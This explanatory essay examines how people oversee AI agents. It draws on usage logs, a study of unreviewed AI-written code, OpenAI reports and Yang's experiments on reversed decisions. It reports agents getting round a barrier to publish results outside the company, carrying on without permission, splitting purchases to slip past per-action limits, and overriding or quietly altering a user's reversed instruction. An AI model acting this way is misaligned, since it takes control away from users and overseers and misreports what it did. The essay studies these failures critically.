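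Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised instead that experienced people don't intervene much more often. The rise in interruptions may not show closer attention. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by saying no, so she seldom needs to interrupt it. Once she stops approving each step, interrupting becomes the main way to stop the agent, so she may do it more often even while watching less.

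The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A language model sorted 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions by their cause. These were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply missing technical context | 32% |
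| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | She had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | She wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Her requirements had changed | 5% |

Most of the agent's stops concerned how to do the task or what the person wanted, and it asked for approval in only about one in nine. About one in seven interruptions came from people who were ready to continue the work themselves. Better coding skills would not have prevented those interruptions, because the agent had done nothing wrong.

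Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic's own staff doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's data on agents built by its customers is less reassuring, because people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as a task grows longer, so people tend to oversee agents less where mistakes are harder to spot. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

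### What the logs leave out

Usage logs are only a partial guide to what people want from an agent. Three people might each let an agent work for 40 minutes without interrupting: one trusts it, another got tired of clicking and went to lunch, and a third would rather write the program herself but has a deadline. Their logs would look the same. Logs also can't show what someone would have chosen under a different default, or why people who disliked the agent after ten sessions stopped before their 750th. These limits also apply to larger samples, such as the one in a later Anthropic report, which covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

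Some people use agents because their employers insist. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. To learn what people want, a developer would have to ask some of them after a session which steps they would rather have done themselves and which the agent should have asked about first. Even then, their answers might not match what they later choose, as with the surveys about delegation.

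### When agents produce more than people can check

He and colleagues analysed records from a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they complete. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, so the study is a useful check on figures from the companies that sell agents.

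By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise came from changes that affected everyone at the company. After allowing for these, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Adding new developers to the count, total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Multiplying that volume by the share of pull requests that received each kind of review gives a rough picture of what happened:

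| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. Automated reviewers covered 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 per cent.

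The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That evidence doesn't rule out hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so its gains were probably larger than most companies should expect.

Counting finished work does not capture this shift. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, but at He and colleagues' company the same measure doubled while review became less thorough. An engineer who delegates a change saves time, but a colleague who never agreed to this may have to check it. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

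### Misreading the task and ignoring its limits

Suppose a person asks an agent to find her a hotel in London but to leave the booking to her. One agent finds a hotel in London, Ontario. Another finds the hotel in England that she would have chosen, and books it. The first agent misunderstood the objective, and asking her what she wanted would have prevented the mistake. The second understood the objective but booked the hotel without her permission. Knowing more about her taste in hotels would make it more confident but wouldn't give it permission to book.

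OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that may have involved both problems. The company had trained an internal model to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one test, it was told to report its results only within the company, but it got round a barrier and published them outside as well. The benchmark's rules called for entrants to publish, so it may have followed the wrong instructions, but that doesn't excuse getting round the barrier.

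OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so an agent can start within its scope and drift out of it even if it understood the task. Training the model to remember instructions helped it follow them for longer.

Checking each action separately can miss their combined effect. If a person lets an agent spend up to £50 per purchase without asking, it could buy four £50 vouchers and use them to buy a £200 mixer. Each purchase is within the limit, but the person never agreed to the mixer. OpenAI paused access to a model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session until the person has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the earlier ones had, and it judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

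In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling people what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, although it was less likely to give up when a task got difficult. Persistence helps an agent finish a task, but it also gives the agent more chances to pass a limit where it should stop.

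Whether an agent stays within its authorised scope needs separate testing, and one test may not be enough. OpenAI had reported that the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model produces documents that follow the person's directions more closely. The claim is about results, and an agent could produce better ones while still doing things that nobody authorised. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. Such a limit doesn't rely on the agent's judgement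 of what it may do, provided the agent can't get round it.

### Changing an earlier direction

An agent may also override a person because it relies on what she wanted before, like the assistant that treats a new taste in coffee as a slip. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested how six language models respond when someone reverses a decision. A simulated executive discussed for ten rounds whether he had been right to remove an employee. He then reversed his position and asked for a letter or announcement to carry out the new decision.

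The models wrote the text in 197 of 270 cases, ranging from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. In 71 of the 197, they made changes nobody had asked for, such as adding an apology. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote the text all 130 times. The models might have resisted less if the executive had given a reason for changing his mind.

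Yang then studied how people react, using scripted replies in place of a live model. In an imaginary investment task, 360 participants first worked with an assistant on a letter supporting a start-up. After another investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant's reply varied:

| The assistant's reply | Sent a letter | Sent a letter that cancelled |
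|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier reasons | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Questioned it by citing their main earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent the altered letter, and 11 of them still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. People in this group felt no more challenged than those whose assistant had obeyed. Counting completed tasks would make the two assistants look almost equally good. Yang therefore proposes measuring "faithful enactment", or whether the completed action carries out the person's current instruction.

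The lower figures for the other replies are harder to judge. Even when the assistant obeyed, 43 per cent of participants later said they would rather suspend than cancel, so some people who sent nothing may have been right to reconsider. But asking whether someone wanted advice reduced the share who went through with their decision by about 28 percentage points. Because a question can affect a person's decision as well as take up their time, an assistant should have a better reason for asking than that the person has changed their mind.

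An earlier instruction can still apply if the person meant it to. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and he was delighted. He had set that rule himself, whereas the models in the experiment acted on a rule they had inferred from the conversation.

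### Measures for judging an assistant

A developer, or a person choosing between assistants, could compare them on six measures:

| Measure | How to find it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human actions saved | Compare her actions on similar tasks with and without the assistant | Time spent checking, and tasks she would rather have kept |
| Work done twice | Count steps that both did when one would have been enough | An assistant that does nothing scores perfectly |
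| Actions reversed | Count the assistant's actions that someone later undoes | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Questions asked | Count them, and note how many answers changed what it did | Whether it should have asked about something else |
| Sense of agency | Ask her soon after the task | She may accept less control for more help |
| Performance once the assistant is removed | Give her a similar task later, without warning, where that is safe | Whether she wants to keep the skill |

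The first four can be partly combined by converting them to time. Suppose two assistants save a person the following minutes in a week (the numbers are invented):

| | Seldom asks | Asks more often |
|---|---|---|
| Work she no longer does | 300 | 260 |
| Answering questions | −10 | −30 |
| Checking results | −90 | −60 |
| Work done twice | −20 | −5 |
| Undoing mistakes | −70 | −15 |
| Net saving | 110 | 150 |

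The assistant that seldom asks saves the user more work, but the one that asks more often saves her more time once checking time is counted. If a colleague does the checking, the total should include the colleague's time too.

How often the assistant faithfully carries out her decisions needs to be counted separately from the time it saves, because a letter that reverses her decision may take no longer to send than the one she asked for. Actions outside its scope also need a separate count, because saving her 150 minutes a week doesn't make up for sometimes spending her money without permission.
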